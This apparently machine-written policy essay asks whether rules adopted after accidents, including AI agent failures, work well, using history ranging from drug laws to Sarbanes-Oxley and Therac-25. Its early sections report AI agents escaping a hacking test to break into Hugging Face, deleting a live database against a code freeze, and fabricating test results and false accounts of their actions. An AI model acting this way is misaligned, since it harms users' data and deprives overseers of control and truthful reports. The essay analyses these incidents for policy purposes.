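# Do Early AI Agent Failures Lead to Good Regulation or to Hasty Rules?

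## The question and how to judge a rule made after an accident

A post-accident rule is a law or regulation that a government adopts because of a particular accident or scandal. The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 is a standard example. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) recounts how the Exxon Valdez tanker spill broke a long deadlock in Congress. The resulting law changed how the country prevents and responds to spills.

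AI agents are AI systems that act through software as well as producing text, and an accident involving them could now lead to such a rule. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped an internal test of their hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill in the US House of Representatives to require a shutdown capability for the most powerful models. The break-in may not have been the only reason for the bill. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) also mentions that the Commerce Department had briefly restricted two models from the developer Anthropic a month earlier. The bill had not become law by late November. Lieu wanted it passed before the new Congress convened, according to Broadband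 Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

Public attention fades, so a legislature that waits for a full investigation may no longer have the votes to act. But if it acts within days, it is working from an early account of the accident. OpenAI called its findings of 21 July preliminary and was still adding to them a week later.

### AI agents and their early failures

An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as code, browsers and other software. Most current agents consist of a language model and a program, called the harness, that gives the model a task and a list of tools. The model returns a request to use a tool, for example to run a command or edit a file. The harness carries out the request, sometimes after the user approves it, and returns the result to the model, which then makes its next request. A session can repeat this loop hundreds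 of times on the user's machine, with the user's privileges. A user can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent may have already run a mistaken command by the time the user notices it.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 207 involved confirmed harm or a demonstrated way to cause it. Of those 207, 44% involved overwriting or corrupting files, 39% deletion and 17% leaked secrets such as passwords. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and erased the user's home directory, because an unescaped tilde stands for that directory. Where the reports recorded how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account in 11%, including fake test results. Where they recorded whether the user could recover, 40%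 of the losses were at least partly permanent.

Other failures were more serious. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of such failures, lists an agent that reportedly wiped a user's entire drive and another that reportedly deleted the live database of the company PocketOS. OpenAI has also reported that its models went beyond the intended boundaries of security tests at two outside evaluators and reached the public internet. The Hugging Face break-in is the most serious of these failures.

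In a smaller case from July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning no changes to the live system, but the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent also reportedly fabricated test results and data. The agent told Lemkin that restoring the database would not work, but he tried it and got the data back.

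When questioned, the agent produced the explanation that it had "panicked". Replit separated development databases from live ones, improved its recovery tools and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. These repairs did not depend on whether the explanation was true, because an agent with no access to the live database cannot delete it.

### Incidents, near misses and catastrophes

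An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or did something its developer or user had not allowed. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. An event can be both. If a permission check had stopped the Replit agent's command, the event would have been a near miss, but also an incident because the agent had violated the freeze.

Official definitions are mostly narrower. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the EU's AI Act both define incidents by harm that has occurred. California's law on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require death, injury or the harm from a catastrophe. The fourth, which requires no harm, covers a model that deceives its developer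 to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. New York has adopted the same list. The Replit deletion would meet none of the four definitions. Sidhu and colleagues also found no widely adopted system for collecting AI near misses, though mature high-risk industries collect theirs routinely.

Catastrophic risk means the risk of harm on the scale of mass death, very large economic damage or lasting loss of human control over AI. An earlier version of New York's law set the threshold at death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or a billion dollars in damage. A deletion that one customer reversed by hand falls far below that threshold.

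In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, widely noticed harm that moves a problem up the political agenda. John Kingdon coined the phrase in 1984, and Thomas Birkland later tightened the definition. DeLeo and colleagues quote Birkland's criteria: the event is sudden and fairly rare, it does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, the harm falls on an identifiable place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time. Because "the possibility of future harm" is enough, a near miss can qualify. Birkland calls these events *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which ones will prompt a legislature to act, and many disasters do not. When one does, it opens a policy window, a short period in which a law can pass that could not pass before.

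### Five tests

Passing a law after a disaster is not evidence that anyone learned from it. DeLeo and colleagues point out that many such laws only add money to existing programmes, without any check on whether those programmes work. Five questions are a better test of a rule made after an accident, and an old campaign against speeding illustrates each one.

In 1955, road accidents killed 324 people in Connecticut, the most in any year of that decade. On 23 December, Governor Abraham Ribicoff announced that every driver convicted of speeding would lose their licence for thirty days on a first offence, sixty on a second and indefinitely on a third. Judges who seemed lax risked not being reappointed. Campbell and Ross re-examined the results in *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding* (1968).

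A rule made after an accident should be judged partly by whether it addressed the real cause. Ribicoff blamed speed. Agent incidents are harder to diagnose because several causes usually combine. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort these causes into system factors (how developers trained and built the agent), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information it received) and cognitive errors (a misread instruction, a bad decision). Under this scheme, the Replit agent's breach of the freeze looks like a cognitive error, and its access to the live database is a contextual factor. Zhong and colleagues traced causes across their 290 reports and found that the model contributed to 168 and the harness to 218, with many reports in both groups. A rule aimed only at models would have missed the harness, the more common contributor. The evidence needed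 to establish the causes of a particular incident, such as activity logs and the model's written reasoning, seldom becomes public.

The most important question is whether harm fell compared with what would have happened without the rule. It is easy to get this wrong, because a fall from one year to the next is not enough to answer it, as the Connecticut figures below show.

A rule should also be judged by the burden it imposes. In the first half of 1956 Connecticut suspended 5,398 licences for speeding, up from 231 in the same months of 1955. Campbell and Ross thought few people would find this burden too great if the crackdown really saved forty lives a year, so judging the burden depends on knowing how much harm the rule prevented. With a new technology, some of the burden is the loss of useful products that nobody builds, which no record shows.

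The crackdown may have created new risks. Before it, almost no licence suspensions in Connecticut were for driving while already suspended. Afterwards, about 4 to 6% were. Campbell and Ross think these people kept driving because they could not manage daily life without a car, though they allow that the police may have been looking harder for them. Courts also seem to have acquitted a larger share of drivers accused of speeding, which weakened the penalty.

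One test of a rule is whether anyone could correct it, which takes someone to measure the results and someone with the power to change the rule. In Connecticut, opponents proposed dropping the compulsory suspension for first offenders and granting restricted permits in hardship cases. Neither proposal softened the official policy. Meanwhile, the governor judged the programme on a single before-and-after comparison.

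### Why accidents fall after a bad year

Deaths fell from 324 in 1955 to 284 in 1956, a drop of 12.3%, and Ribicoff declared the programme "definitely worthwhile". But the crackdown came because 1955 was so bad. Unusually bad years tend to be followed by more ordinary ones whatever a government does, a pattern statisticians call regression to the mean.

If the average and the year-to-year spread of deaths are stable, and the relation between one year and the next is roughly linear, the expected number of deaths in the year after a bad one is *m* + *r*(*x* − *m*), where *m* is the long-run average, *x* is the number in the bad year, and *r* is the correlation between one year and the next. For example, suppose an invented state averages 270 deaths a year and *r* is one half. After a year with 324 deaths, the expected number is 270 + 27, or 297, which is a fall of 27 even if nobody does anything.

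Campbell and Ross looked at the two years as part of a longer series, from 1951 to 1959. The drop after the crackdown was less than half the size of the jump just before it, and only slightly larger than drops in several other years. They then compared Connecticut with four neighbouring states. Deaths per head fell in all four in 1956, and in Rhode Island, which had no such crackdown, they fell by more than in Connecticut.

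The later years give some evidence that Ribicoff's crackdown worked, which the first year does not. From 1957 to 1959 Connecticut's death rate kept falling while Rhode Island's climbed, and the gap between Connecticut and the four states together widened every year. Regression to the mean can explain one year's fall from a peak, but it is not a plausible explanation for a gap that keeps growing. The strongest statistical test available gave a result that chance alone would produce about 5 to 7 times in 100. Campbell and Ross concluded that the decline was real and sustained, but that they had no unequivocal proof the crackdown caused it. The evidence does not support the claim that the crackdown saved forty lives in its first year, but it may have had a smaller and slower effect.

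Agent incidents will be harder to interpret than road deaths. After a cluster of incidents, the numbers tend to fall back towards their trend, so a useless rule passed at that point could look effective for a few months. If the use of agents keeps growing, the trend itself may well rise, which could make even a good rule look useless. Analysts can adjust for growing traffic by counting road deaths per mile driven, but nobody publishes a comparable count of agent runs.

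A rule can also change how many incidents get recorded. Campbell and Ross cite Prussia, where recorded suicides rose by 20% between 1882 and 1883, when the national civil service took over the records from local police. A law that requires companies to report incidents will probably raise the number reported, at least at first.

### Why famous cases mislead

The cases that people remember are not a random sample of what happened. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) shows how strongly a collection of cases depends on how they became public. It holds 487 public records of agent-related events from 2022 to 2026, of which 184, or 38%, involved real harm to someone. That percentage is almost no guide to how dangerous agents are, because it depends on the mix of sources. Real harm occurred in 5 of the 285 records that came from researchers demonstrating or privately disclosing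 a weakness, and in 179 of the 202 that came from attacks in the wild or from failures with no attacker. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself took the action, the share with real harm was 24%, and it rose to 40% when Kumar and colleagues left out the ten websites that supplied the most records. The registry includes very few cases in which safeguards worked, because few people report them.

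The history of regulation has the same problem. People remember the Exxon Valdez partly because a major law followed. Accidents that led to no law are forgotten, and so are dull rules that passed without an accident and worked. A list of celebrated reforms therefore makes lawmaking after accidents look better than it is, and a list of notorious blunders makes it look worse. Such cases can show how a rule succeeded or failed, but not how often that happens. It helps to study whole classes of events. Birkland's *After Disaster* does this for earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and covers the policy process's failures as well as its successes.

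## How an accident becomes a law

Kingdon based the standard account of how an event turns into a law on 247 interviews in Washington in the late 1970s with people who worked on health and transport policy. He described three streams that run mostly separately. The first is conditions that officials have come to see as problems. The second is proposals, which specialists circulate and revise for years. The third is politics, meaning elections, the national mood and pressure from organised groups. A policy window opens when a sudden problem or a political change lets somebody join the streams.

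Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who have put years into one proposal and are looking for a problem to attach it to. They may be legislators, officials, lobbyists or academics. Because of their work, the remedy often exists before the accident happens. Policy windows close when attention moves on, when officials feel they have dealt with the matter by passing something, or when nobody has a workable text ready. An existing text therefore has a large advantage over a better one that would take a year to write.

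Birkland's work on focusing events suggests that an accident's effect on policy depends partly on who is there to use the attention. An accident gives groups that want change a vivid example, while groups that benefit from current policy try to present it as a freak occurrence. Birkland found that an organised body of scientists and engineers pressed for preventive measures against earthquakes, but no group of comparable strength did so for hurricanes. Hurricanes drew a great deal of attention, but less of it led to preventive policy.

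### Availability cascades

Attention to a risk can also generate more attention. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein built on the availability heuristic, a finding from psychology that people judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. An availability cascade begins when someone voices alarm about a risk. Others hear it, find the risk easier to imagine, and repeat the alarm, which makes the risk seem even more likely to the next people who hear it.

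Kuran and Sunstein distinguished two ways a cascade of public concern grows. Some people know little about the risk and take other people's concern as evidence. Others have doubts but keep quiet because doubting looks callous. Legislators face both pressures, especially the reputational one, because a vote against a safety bill after a tragedy is hard to explain to voters. Activists, journalists and companies can deliberately start a cascade by publicising a well-chosen case.

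Kuran and Sunstein's main example was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built on and around a buried chemical dump. In 1978 residents organised, the national press covered the story, and the state and federal governments declared emergencies and moved families out. Congress passed the Superfund law on toxic waste sites in December 1980. Kuran and Sunstein argued that the evidence never justified the level of alarm, because researchers had not established serious harm to the residents' health.

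The theory explains how a weakly supported fear can produce a law, but it does not show that any particular fear is weakly supported. People also talk more about a danger when they have just learned something true about it, and to an outside observer this looks much the same as the spread of a weakly supported fear. Kuran and Sunstein accepted that a cascade can do good by drawing attention to a risk that governments have neglected.

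### Most disasters change little

These theories mostly grew out of cases in which a crisis did lead to regulation. In *Recalibrating risk*, the closing chapter of a volume on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) warn that people often assert a link between crisis and regulation but seldom test it. They suggest that Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy and American mass shootings may have produced no significant regulatory change. (Katrina is arguable, because Congress reorganised the federal emergency agency in 2006.) They also cite the acid rain programme of 1990 as a major rule that did not follow a crisis.

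The broadest test, *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021), examined whether countries that had suffered unusually frequent or severe natural disasters later improved their policies for reducing disaster risk. The policy data came from a United Nations programme in which governments scored their own progress, from 1 to 5, on 22 activities such as early warning and public education. For each of 85 countries, the researchers measured how the average score changed between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015, then compared that change with the country's disasters in 2007–2011.

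What counts as a shock differs from country to country, so the study compared disasters with each country's own past. Its database therefore includes 10,976 events from 1970 to 2011, although the policy scores cover only eight years. Floods and storms killed 21 people in Australia during the study period, nearly three times its long-run average, and 15 in Canada, less than half its average. The policy score changed little in either country.

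Nohrstedt and colleagues found that about three quarters of the countries they studied reported better policy in the later period. But improvement had only a very weak, slightly negative correlation with disasters, whether they counted events, deaths, people affected or economic losses. Chile and Japan both suffered losses several times their normal level, yet Chile then reported the second-largest improvement of all the countries, while Japan reported none after the 2011 tsunami and the Fukushima nuclear accident.

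Japan also shows a limit of the measure. It replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012, an important post-accident reform, but its general score did not change. The scores are self-reported, describe broad national policy rather than particular laws, and omit anything that took effect after 2015.

An earlier study, Wanner's *Drivers of Change in National Disaster Governance under the Hyogo Framework* (2020), used the same UN scores and disaster database but found that several measures of disaster frequency and severity were associated with changes in policy. Wanner compared each report with the one before it, classed the changes as negative, negligible or positive, and controlled for a country's previous score, foreign aid and level of schooling. Countries whose citizens could hold officials to account also seemed more likely to improve. Wanner advised caution about the results, partly because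 governments may interpret the five-point scale differently.

Since the data largely overlap, the disagreement must come mostly from method. Some disasters probably do help change policy, in some countries and under some conditions. But if disasters regularly led to large reforms, we should be able to see the effect without relying on a particular statistical model. An accident gives reformers an opportunity, but usually little changes.

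### The 1938 drug law

Two American drug laws show where the text of a law comes from when an accident leads to one. Before 1938 the main federal law on medicines was the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, which let the government seize adulterated or mislabelled products but did not require anyone to test a drug before selling it. In 1933 officials at the Department of Agriculture, which then housed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), wrote a replacement. Royal Copeland, a physician and senator from New York, introduced it that June. Makers of patent medicines fought the bill, as did newspapers that relied partly on their advertising. Copeland rewrote it several times, but after four years Congress had still not passed it.

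In the summer of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug that patients had been taking as tablets or powder. Its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous industrial solvent. The company checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and smell, but not for toxicity, and in September sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide". More than 100 people died, many of them children.

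FDA inspectors traced almost all of the 240 gallons the company had made. They could legally seize it because "elixir" implied a solution in alcohol, and the product contained no alcohol. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no power to take it off the shelves.

President Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938. Most of it came from a bill that had been in Congress since 1933, including its controls on cosmetics and medical devices, which had nothing to do with the elixir. After the deaths, the Secretary of Agriculture recommended controls on new drugs, and Congress added a clause to the bill requiring manufacturers to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. They could sell the drug after 60 days unless the agency objected.

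Congress could pass the 1938 Act within months of the accident because most of it came from an older bill. The accident persuaded enough legislators to vote for the bill and led them to add its most important section. It also helped that chemists identified the solvent within weeks and nobody could seriously dispute that a simple toxicity test would have revealed the danger. Some of the AI bills now in legislatures also predate the incident that helped them.

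### The 1962 amendments

The next major drug law began with a dispute over prices. In December 1959 Estes Kefauver, a Democratic senator from Tennessee who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, opened hearings on the drug industry. His staff presented evidence of enormous markups, including one above 1,000% on a steroid. Witnesses also told the subcommittee that companies were promoting drugs with little proof that they worked. Kefauver's 1961 bill would have made companies license their patents to competitors after three years and prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe. By early summer 1962 a Senate committee had stripped out the patent provisions and weakened much of the rest.

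A West German company had sold thalidomide as a sedative since 1957. Women who took it in early pregnancy gave birth to children with severely malformed limbs. By the usual estimate, there were around 10,000 such children worldwide. The company withdrew the drug in November 1961. It had never reached the US market because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had repeatedly judged the manufacturer's evidence of safety inadequate and asked for more. The *Washington Post* told her story on its front page on 15 July 1962, and in October Congress unanimously passed a strengthened bill.

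The Kefauver-Harris Amendments required "adequate and well-controlled investigations" showing that a new drug worked. New drugs were no longer approved automatically after 60 days, so companies had to wait for the FDA to approve them. The amendments also required researchers to obtain consent from patients in drug trials, with some exceptions. They did not restore Kefauver's remedy for high prices, the compulsory licensing of patents.

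The new law only partly fit the accident. Kelsey had already used the powers of the 1938 Act to keep thalidomide off the American market, and the new test of effectiveness had no bearing on birth defects, since thalidomide worked well enough as a sedative. But the drug had reached some Americans through a gap in the law. The company hoping to sell it had given about 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,000 doctors as "investigational" samples, with hardly any record-keeping, and the FDA later counted 17 affected American children. The new rules on trials addressed that gap, but the provision that most affected the industry came from the price hearings.

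### What the 1962 law cost

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known attempt to measure that effect. Companies had introduced roughly 40 new chemical entities a year in the decade before the law, and about 16 a year from then until the end of the decade in which it passed. Peltzman fitted a model to the earlier years that related new drugs to the size of the market. When he projected it forward, he found that the old rate should have continued without the law, so he attributed the whole fall to the law. He also concluded that patients had been wasting little money on useless drugs for the law to prevent, based on how sales of new drugs held up once doctors had experience with them. He estimated that, on balance, the law cost consumers as much as a 5 to 10% tax on all their spending on medicines.

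The projection is the weak point, because introductions of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962 and fell in other countries too. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had no similar requirement to prove effectiveness in the 1960s. New drugs per dollar of research fell about threefold in Britain during the decade and about sixfold in the United States. They concluded that the American law had roughly doubled the cost of developing a drug. That is still a heavy burden, but other causes explain a good part of the decline.

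Peltzman's estimate of the benefits looks weaker. The 1962 law also told the FDA to check the effectiveness of drugs it had approved since 1938 on safety alone. By 1984 the agency had ruled on more than 3,200 products and found 1,051, nearly a third, not effective. Many may have sold little, so the count doesn't directly measure money saved, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that doctors had already stopped using the useless drugs. The FDA also told its critics that the missing new drugs were mostly minor variants and that important ones kept arriving at about the same rate as before.

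The evidence indicates that the law reduced innovation, though by less than Peltzman estimated, and had a benefit that he missed, but neither effect has much to do with thalidomide.

### The iron law of financial regulation

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, thinks this kind of mismatch is the normal result of legislating in a crisis. In her essay *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, she argues that Congress passes major financial laws in crises, when it knows little about what has happened, and adopts ready-made remedies that often fit the problem badly. She adds that the laws' flaws grow as markets change, and that the American system of checks and balances makes the laws very hard to revise.

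Romano's argument in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (2014) rests on legislators' incentives more than on their ignorance. Legislators may know that nobody yet understands the crisis, but if they want to be re-elected, they can explain "doing something" to anxious voters much more easily than waiting. Leaving the details to an agency helps, because legislators can take credit if the rules work and blame the agency if they don't. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which followed the global financial crisis, called for 400 sets of final rules and 87 studies. By the act's first anniversary, agencies had missed 104 deadlines.

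Once a law is in place, the incentive to revisit it disappears. The public loses interest, and companies that have paid to comply may come to like the rule because it keeps out competitors. *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?* (Romano, 2024) cites Lloyd Blankfein, then head of Goldman Sachs, who compared burdensome regulation to a moat around the bank's business. Romano proposes making such laws expire unless Congress renews them.

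### Sarbanes-Oxley as the test case

Romano's leading example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The energy company Enron had collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts, and in June 2002 the telecoms company WorldCom admitted to billions of dollars in false accounts. President Bush signed the Act five weeks later. It required listed companies to have audit committees of independent directors, barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and made chief executives certify the accounts. Its most expensive provision, section 404, requires management to assess the company's internal financial controls and, for larger companies, requires an outside auditor to attest to them.

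Policy entrepreneurs had been promoting most of these ideas for years, and Romano (2005) argues in *Quack Corporate Governance* that the research available in 2002 gave them little support. Studies of independent boards found no improvement in company performance, and neither did any of four studies of independent audit committees. This is a fair criticism of anyone who promised better performance, but Congress was mainly trying to prevent false accounts, and a company can publish honest accounts without becoming more profitable.

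Later evidence is more favourable to the law than Romano's assessment, but it is not conclusive. Coates and Srinivasan (2014), in *SOX after Ten Years*, reviewed 120 papers. Surveys of informed people suggested that financial reporting had improved. The direct costs were substantial and most burdensome for small companies, but they fell over time, partly because regulators changed how they applied the Act. The D&O Diary's *Looking at the Costs and Benefits of SOX* (2014) summarises the same review: few of the dire consequences that critics had predicted came about, but it is also hard to show that the Act did more good than harm. One reason is that nearly all listed companies became subject to the Act at about the same time, which left researchers without a good comparison group.

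Smaller companies that are exempt from the auditor's attestation offer a partial comparison. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) looked at 100 companies that had corrected their published accounts in 2022 and 2023. Of the 56 exempt companies, 41 (73%) reported both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 26 of the 44 others (59%). Attestation may improve controls, but the difference could also arise because small companies have weaker controls anyway, and the sample does not represent companies in general. In another GAO sample, of 96 companies, those without the exemption had 19% higher compliance costs.

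The Act's history partly supports the claim that crisis laws are hard to undo. Romano notes that Congress took eight years to exempt the smallest companies from attestation. In June 2025 a House subcommittee was still discussing the thresholds, and a draft bill would raise the limit for a "smaller reporting company" from $250 million to $500 million in publicly held shares (Thomson Reuters, *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens*, 2025). Exemptions by size may not remove the whole burden. Allen and Lewis-Western (2025) told the same subcommittee that financial regulation has important indirect costs that may not depend on company size. But regulators could adjust how the law was applied without waiting for Congress, and they were responsible for part of the fall in direct costs that Coates and Srinivasan describe.

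### Testing the iron law

One law cannot establish a pattern, so Romano later tested her theory statistically. The 2024 article examines 25 important banking laws passed between 1927 and 2010, drawn from a list compiled by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It counts a law as crisis-driven if Congress passed it during, or within two years after, one of three banking crises (the Great Depression, the savings and loan crisis of 1984–1991 and the global financial crisis of 2007–2010). Ten laws qualify. The sample excludes Sarbanes-Oxley because it applies to listed companies of every kind, not specifically to banks.

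Romano found that the crisis-driven laws cluster in time more than chance would explain, while the other fifteen occur at random. To measure how much each law regulates, she counted words that impose binding constraints and conditional words that make a text more complex. The crisis-driven laws scored three to four times higher than the others, and banking regulations grew faster after those laws passed.

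*The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* (Romano, 2025), a workshop draft, examines whether Congress also deliberates less in a crisis. It compares the same two groups of laws on press coverage, procedure and voting. Some comparisons omit laws that Congress passed inside larger bills or by other procedures, so the totals vary.

| | Crisis-driven laws | Other laws |
|---|---|---|
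| Banking stories on the *New York Times* front page in the year before the final vote (average) | 39.6 | 2.1 |
| Committee held a hearing on the bill or a related one | 4 of 10 | 11 of 15 |
| House restricted amendments | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Majorities of the two parties voted on opposite sides in the House | 5 of 9 | 0 of 14 |
| President faced a Congress controlled by the other party | 6 of 10 | 4 of 15 |

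The difference in press coverage is very large, which fits the theory of focusing events. Public opinion differed much less between the two groups of years. When the polling firm Gallup asked Americans to name the country's most important problem, hardly any said banking in either group, and the small difference could easily be chance.

The evidence on deliberation is more mixed. The gap in hearings is not statistically significant by the usual standard, and Romano could not separate it from a general decline in hearings over the decades. The gap in restrictions on amendments is significant, and she argues that a general trend does not explain it. But all seven crisis laws passed under such restrictions date from 1987 or later, when the restrictions were becoming normal in the House. The comparison also leaves out four ordinary laws that the House passed under a fast-track procedure, which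 also bars amendments but requires a two-thirds majority.

Restricted debate cannot explain why the two Depression laws were so far-reaching. The House debated the Banking Acts of 1933 and 1935 under open rules, the second for fifteen hours, and yet regulation grew faster around that crisis than around either of the others. The draft also concludes that crisis laws tend to pass when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, but six of the ten laws it counts did not. The three laws with the largest effects, those of 1933, 1935 and 2010, did pass under one-party control.

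More fundamentally, the draft does not measure whether the laws worked. Romano acknowledges that there is no accepted measure of a law's quality, so she uses the quality of the procedure as a stand-in. Judging a law by its procedure is reasonable but can be imprecise, as the history of drug regulation shows. Kefauver's hearings were long and thorough, yet much of the resulting law had little to do with the accident that got it passed.

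The economist Francesco Trebbi had raised related doubts about the earlier article in *Discussion of “Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?”* (2024). He accepted that regulation follows crises but thought three banking crises were too few to establish an iron law. If currency and inflation crises are also counted, the United States had twelve episodes between 1915 and 2016, covering about one year in three, which makes it hard to tell which crisis a law is responding to. Trebbi also showed that word counts can mislead. A standard word-based index did not capture how a 2005 law loosened the rules for oil and gas companies, because a text that removes duties can be as long and use "shall" as often as one that imposes them.

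Trebbi's most important objection is that the results, even if they are right, can be read differently because a crisis also provides information. If it reveals that banks were carrying risks nobody had understood, a long and complicated law may be the correct response, and Romano's figures would look the same. To show that crisis laws contain bad provisions, someone would have to compare them with what a well-informed legislature would have chosen, and nobody has done that.

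### Laws without a crisis

Other scholars dispute the premise that financial laws come from crises. In *Financial Crises and Legislation*, Conti-Brown and Ohlrogge (2022) ranked American financial laws by importance, using a citation-based method similar to the one search engines use to rank pages. They found that the crisis pattern fits securities laws strongly but banking laws far less. They concluded that banking reformers would be unwise to wait for the next crash.

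Romano replies that her critics have misread her. She says she argued that every financial crisis produces important laws, and that these laws regulate more than others do, but not that important laws come only from crises. Her earlier essay, however, did call enactment "invariably crisis driven". Fifteen of the 25 laws in her sample passed in ordinary times, so the data support only the narrower claim.

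Ordinary politics and business can also create an opportunity to change the law. In 1998 the bank Citicorp merged with the insurance group Travelers, although the law allowed the combined company to keep all its businesses only temporarily. Congress changed the law the following year.

Even when a crisis starts the process, lawmakers do not always rush. After the banking panic of 1907, Congress set up a commission that studied monetary systems at home and abroad and published more than thirty volumes of research. Its chairman, Senator Nelson Aldrich, proposed a central reserve association that bankers would control. Woodrow Wilson won the presidency in 1912 on a platform that opposed the Aldrich plan. His party borrowed much of the plan's technical content but put a government board in charge, and Congress created the Federal Reserve in December 1913, six years after the panic.

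## Why the first explanation of an accident is often wrong

Lawmakers can learn from a crisis, as Trebbi argued, but only if somebody explains it correctly. A rule made after an accident rests on a diagnosis, meaning an account of what caused the accident, and the earliest diagnosis usually has the least evidence behind it.

### What investigators look for

Investigators usually follow a manual, and every manual is based on assumptions about how accidents happen. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) compared eight of these manuals. All eight treated an accident as the end of a chain of events, influenced by background conditions such as poor training. They generally directed investigators to consider people, technology, organisation and information. The paper concludes that the causes investigators find reflect the assumptions they started with.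 Those causes then typically become the list of things to fix, so a factor missing from the manual is likely to go unfixed. The paper analysed manuals rather than investigations, so it does not show how often these assumptions lead to a wrong explanation.

A major accident does not always expose a bad assumption. Reiman and Rollenhagen (2011) note that people have sometimes explained such accidents in a way that fits the theory of safety they already held. Even a sound finding may not determine the remedy. *What you find is not always what you fix* (Lundberg et al., 2010) describes how considerations other than the causes influence what investigators recommend.

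Knowing how events ended also distorts judgement, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people short accounts of little-known events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of several outcomes had been. He told some of them which outcome had occurred, and they rated it as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew.

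FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's experiments, with 890 participants, and two failures. Many experiments of other designs have found hindsight bias, so the effect is probably real, but nobody knows how strongly it affects accident investigators. If it does affect them, they may settle too early on a cause that looks obvious. They may also judge an operator or pilot too harshly, because they know which of many alarms mattered and the person at the controls did not.

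### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation machine for treating cancer, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died from the effects. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed what happened from lawsuits and regulators' files.

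The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times as strong, with a target in its path to produce the X-rays and a filter to spread them out. A turntable moved the right equipment into place. If the strong beam came on without the target and filter in its path, the patient could receive a huge dose. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical locks to guard against this, but AECL left much of that job to software on the Therac-25. The company's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors because the company assumed that testing had already reduced them.

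The first overdose was in Marietta, Georgia. The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could have failed to spread its beam. AECL's engineers said this was impossible, and nobody investigated properly.

The second was in Hamilton, Ontario, on 26 July 1985. The machine stopped after five seconds and its display showed that the patient had received no dose. The operator pressed a key to continue, which was normal practice, and made five attempts in all. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), compared with about 200 in a typical single treatment.

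AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault. They suspected that one of three small switches that reported the turntable's position had briefly failed, and while testing this idea they found weaknesses in the design. In September the company modified the machines and told hospitals that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. Yet in its final report to the FDA, which regulates medical devices, AECL conceded that it could "only suspect" the cause. The FDA audited the modifications and hospitals returned to normal operation. Leveson and Turner think a software error was the more probable cause, because the machine's behaviour and the patient's injuries resembled those in a later accident that AECL did trace to software.

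The safety claim then made the next overdose harder to recognise. In December 1985 a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn on her hip. Hospital staff considered many explanations and X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. As Leveson and Turner recount, the hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had not believed it was an overdose because of the new safety devices and the figure AECL had quoted. AECL told the hospital that the machine could not have caused the burn and that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although it knew about the injury in Hamilton.

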